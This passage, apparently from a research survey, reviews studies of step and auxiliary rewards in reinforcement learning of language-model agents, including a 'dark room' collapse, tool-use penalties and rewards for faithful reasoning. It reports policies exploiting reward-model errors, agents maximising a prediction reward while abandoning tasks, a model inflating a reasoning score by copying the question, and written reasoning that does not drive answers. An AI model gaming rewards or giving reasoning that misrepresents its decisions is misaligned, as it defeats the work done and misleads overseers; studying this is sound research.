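| Before training | 39.0 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 51.1 | 59.3 | 47.0 |
| Judge also trained | 55.6 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| Tasks also adapted | 60.2 | 63.6 | 56.4 |

Adapting the tasks improved both the judge and the policy, as the theory predicts. The adaptation also gave the policy more suitable tasks to train on, so the experiment can't show how much of the policy's last gain came from better step scores. In the training curves for ALFWorld and a computer-use benchmark, the combined reward does better than the outcome reward alone. Wang and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on separate sets of easy and hard tasks.

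A judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld against a learned step-reward model. In each round, the policy eventually exploited errors in the reward model and stopped improving. Retraining the reward model on new rollouts allowed further progress, and success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, and finally 88.1%.

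## Side effects of extra rewards on accuracy, tool use and reasoning

A learned judge can damage training when the policy exploits its mistakes. A reward calculated correctly by fixed rules can do even more damage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found this with a reward that was tiny compared with the reward for success.

### A reward for accurate predictions

Wang trained agents on ALFWorld's household tasks with GRPO. At each step, the agent also had to predict what it would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with the real observation and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward for step t was

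r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with λ = 0.1.

An agent that can predict the results of its actions should plan better. The reward also looks safe because the step rewards total at most 0.1 over a whole rollout, while completing the task earned 10. Their total is λ times the difference between the last score and the first. The table gives success rates on 140 tasks after training.

| Model | Outcome reward only | With prediction reward |
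|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| 4B | 42.9 | 0.7 |
| 8B | 45.0 | 0.0 |

By the end, the agents' predictions were perfect, but they used all 50 steps without completing their tasks. The paper's title refers to the puzzle of why people don't retreat to a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, if minds try to minimise surprise as some theories claim.

The 4B agent was ahead of its comparison run early on and reached 34.4% on validation tasks at step 25, but its score had collapsed to zero by step 85. Someone running a shorter experiment could have concluded that the reward was speeding up learning.

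### How a small reward took over

The collapse came from a feedback loop:

1. Early in training, many groups contain only failures.
2. In these groups, most of the differences in reward come from the predictions.
3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ and turns these tiny differences into large advantages.
4. The policy learns to act in ways that make the next observation easy to predict, such as staying in familiar places.
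5. It completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures. In one run, their share rose from just over half to 100%.

The training software made the advantages especially large because it calculated the mean and standard deviation over individual steps, up to 200 in a group of four rollouts. For example, if the prediction score rises from 0 to 1 at four of 200 steps, falls from 1 to 0 at four others, and stays the same at the rest, the rewards are +0.1, −0.1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The eight steps where the score changes therefore get advantages of +5 or −5. Wang measured values between 5 and 9. Reducing λ to 0.01 did not prevent the collapse.

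Limiting the total to 0.1 gave no protection because the normalization never used the total. The guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply either, because the score depended on the policy's own predictions and not only on the environment's state.

### What the control runs show

Wang then changed one part of the method at a time. These results are for the 4B model on the same 140 tasks.

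| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 42.9 |
| Prediction reward added | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, no division by standard deviation | 52.9 |
| Outcome reward only, no division by standard deviation | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups removed | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately and capped | 27.9 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, so the division was a necessary part of the cause. Even then, the agent did at least as well without the prediction reward, which suggests the reward taught it nothing useful.

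Removing all-failure groups also prevented the collapse, even though the software still divided by the standard deviation. This supports the idea that the damage came mainly from those groups.

In the capped version, Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to at most λ. Success did not collapse, but it was well below the comparison run's, and a second pair of runs gave a similar result. DM-PRM also normalizes its step scores separately and then applies a weight, yet it raised success on ALFWorld. A cap therefore isn't enough to raise success if the reward measures the wrong thing.

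Another control replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of similar spread. Success on a smaller validation set fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the outcome reward alone, but not to zero. Random rewards interfere with learning, but the policy can't learn to increase them.

The algorithm mattered too. Training also collapsed with GiGPO, which kept the division by a group's standard deviation, but not with PPO or RLOO, which do not divide by it.

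Most of these controls were run once, and every run used only about a quarter of the rollouts in a standard ALFWorld training run. The collapse is better established, since it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and standard normalization throughout, without any of the protective changes.

An extra reward can ruin training even on a fairly easy task that doesn't need it. On a version of the WebShop simulation with only 1,000 products, the agent bought the right product about 60% of the time after training without the prediction reward and 1% of the time after training with it. WebShop gives partial scores for similar products, so rollouts rarely have identical outcomes. But Wang found that their scores could be close enough for the prediction reward to dominate from the start.

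### The same predictions as a training loss

An agent can also learn to predict observations without receiving a reward for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, added two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. One trains the model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the action. The other trains it to identify the action from the observations before and after it. The total loss is

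L = L_RL + λ₁ · L_prediction + λ₂ · L_action,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar method.

These losses bypass the advantage calculation, so GRPO can't amplify them. They also don't reward the agent for choosing a predictable situation, because they train it only on what happened after the action it took.

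The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | With EnvRL | WebShop | With EnvRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.8 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 94.5 | 75.2 | 76.3 |

Success rates rose in all eight comparisons. For the 1.5B model with GRPO, the 10.2-point gain on WebShop is nearly four standard errors, but the 4.6-point gain on ALFWorld is only about one and a half. The agents also needed fewer turns and wrote shorter responses when they succeeded.

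Much of that ALFWorld gain came from tasks that GRPO had learned poorly. Success at putting two objects somewhere rose from 53.5% to 71.9%, while success at putting one object somewhere barely changed (85.3% to 85.9%). The easy-data explanation predicts this difference. But success at examining an object under a lamp stayed at about 54%, so a low success rate did not guarantee a gain.

The researchers started the loss weights at 0.2 for the 1.5B model and reduced them to zero during training. Keeping the weights constant lowered success on both benchmarks, and starting them at 0.4 eliminated nearly all the gain.

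It is less clear that the agents improved because they understood their environment better. In the Dark Room study, Wang also used predictions as a training loss, which raised the 4B model's average success on ALFWorld from 44.1% to 59.5% over three runs. But training on predictions shuffled between situations gave 81.4% and 67.9% in two runs, and training on random words gave 87.1% in one. More passes over the ordinary training data gave 48.6%. Wang concludes that the extra updates stabilise training whatever their content. At 8B, however, training on correct predictions made success collapse to zero in two of three runs, so a training loss isn't always safe either.

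Wang and colleagues did not run EnvRL with shuffled or random targets, so its gains may have a similar cause.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model only to predict observations, and its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. Success still reached 34.6% when they rewarded the model for matching observations from unrelated situations, and 30.4% when they assigned rewards by coin flip. All three trained versions repeated themselves much less than the untrained model. So an auxiliary reward can appear to help even if the policy learns little from what the reward measures.

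The prediction reward did not cause a collapse in that experiment. Che and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded actions and observations, so the policy could not raise its reward by seeking out predictable situations.

### Fewer tool calls at similar accuracy

The easy-data explanation is about accuracy, but developers also care how an agent reaches its answer. An extra reward for efficiency may matter most on easy tasks, because it can still rank rollouts when they all succeed.

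Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, used this idea to train agents that can search Wikipedia and run Python. Their method, EAPO, samples 16 rollouts per question and disables tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the agent can manage without tools. It then multiplies each rollout's reward by

(1 − p̂) + p̂ · exp(−(c − c_min)),

where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts in the group, c is the number of tool calls in this rollout, and c_min is the smallest number in any correct rollout.

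A correct rollout that makes two more calls than necessary keeps 89% of its reward if only 2 of the 16 rollouts are correct, but 24% if 14 are. The penalty therefore strongly discourages unnecessary calls on easy questions but hardly discourages tool use on hard ones. Oddly, extra tool calls also make the punishment for a badly formatted rollout milder, because the formula shrinks its reward of −1 toward zero.

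The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and four multi-hop question benchmarks. The scores for the multi-hop questions are F1.

| Model and tasks | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Tool calls, GRPO | Tool calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 55.0 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 3B, multi-hop | 36.3 | 42.9 | 2.54 | 2.01 |
| 7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
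| 7B, multi-hop | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

Across all nine benchmarks, the average score rose by about 5 points for the 3B model and 4 points for the 7B model, and tool calls fell by about 18% for both. EAPO also gives more weight to certain tokens, so the penalty did not cause all of these changes. Removing only the penalty from the 7B version raised tool calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2.

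An extra reward can change an agent's behaviour without improving its accuracy. On HotpotQA, the 7B agent's F1 was 54.4 with GRPO and 54.1 with EAPO, but EAPO cut tool calls per question from 2.62 to 1.99.

There is weaker evidence that EAPO reduces needless tool use on easy questions in particular. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the untrained 7B model solved 90.2% without tools. After EAPO training, it still made 1.01 tool calls per problem, compared with 1.08 after GRPO. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems and that measuring needless tool use would require a set ranging from easy to hard.

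Agents can also get worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *AlphaBet* (2026), dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation made forecasting agents overconfident in their probabilities, although their top choice was right about as often. Travel-planning agents in the STAR experiments also got worse at answering ordinary questions, which their scores on travel requests didn't measure.

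### Rewards for the reasoning itself

An outcome reward also does not measure whether the written reasoning led to the answer, which matters to people who read the reasoning to check a model's work. Most of the evidence comes from models that write a single answer without tools, so it applies only indirectly to agents.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained such models on puzzles and measured two properties of their reasoning. The first, causal importance, is low if the model had already settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and calculated p_k, the probability that the model would still give the same final answer. The measure is

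CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The second property, sufficiency, depends on whether the reasoning makes sense on its own. The researchers remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to infer the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

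When a 3B model was trained separately on 40 tasks with an outcome reward, the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately were on average at least as accurate as models trained to reason first. With the outcome reward, the models had learned to solve these tasks without using their written reasoning.

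Yu and colleagues then added one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Training on either score generally improved both scores, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could increase its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed the copied text.

The extra rewards did not reliably raise accuracy even on tasks that the starting model almost never solved, so easy training data were not the only reason accuracy stayed the same. According to the paper, these rewards contain no additional information about the task. The same could be true of an agent's auxiliary reward, so if accuracy doesn't improve, that isn't enough to show that the training set was easy.

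Rewards for better reasoning don't always work. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a similar reward did not make models' reasoning more faithful to how they decided whether to act or abstain. The reward measured how much a decision changed when the researchers altered the reasoning, but a model could increase it by relying on the presence of some reasoning, whatever the text said. Repeated runs with an accuracy-only reward also differed more than runs with different rewards did.

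*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that search agents trained with outcome rewards often reason unfaithfully even when their answers are right. Its method adds rewards for reasoning that agrees with the retrieved information and for answers that follow from the reasoning.

Rewarding some correct answers more than others can sometimes improve accuracy too. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained single-answer models on 30 competition problems without giving them the solutions. The main reward favoured answers that agreed with the majority of eight attempts. A small bonus ranked the attempts within that majority, so training could continue even when all eight agreed.

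One version of the bonus favoured confident reasoning. Another, called UID-Conj., favoured reasoning in which the model's uncertainty varied widely overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. With UID-Conj., the 1.7B model averaged 27.6% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 25.5% with majority agreement alone and 26.0% with a random bonus. In the paper's separate statistical analysis, the gain over majority agreement was smaller, at 1.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The 4B model averaged 39.6% both with and without the bonus.

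A version without reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence. Gwak and Ritter fine-tuned the 1.7B model on its own correct solutions, giving more weight to those that UID-Conj. rated higher. Average accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 27.6% when every correct solution had equal weight, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

Reasoning that another model rated higher was not necessarily better for training. Among correct solutions, that model tended to prefer those chosen for confidence to randomly chosen ones, but it rated those chosen by UID-Conj. slightly worse than random ones. Yet weighting the solutions by UID-Conj. produced higher accuracy than weighting them by confidence.
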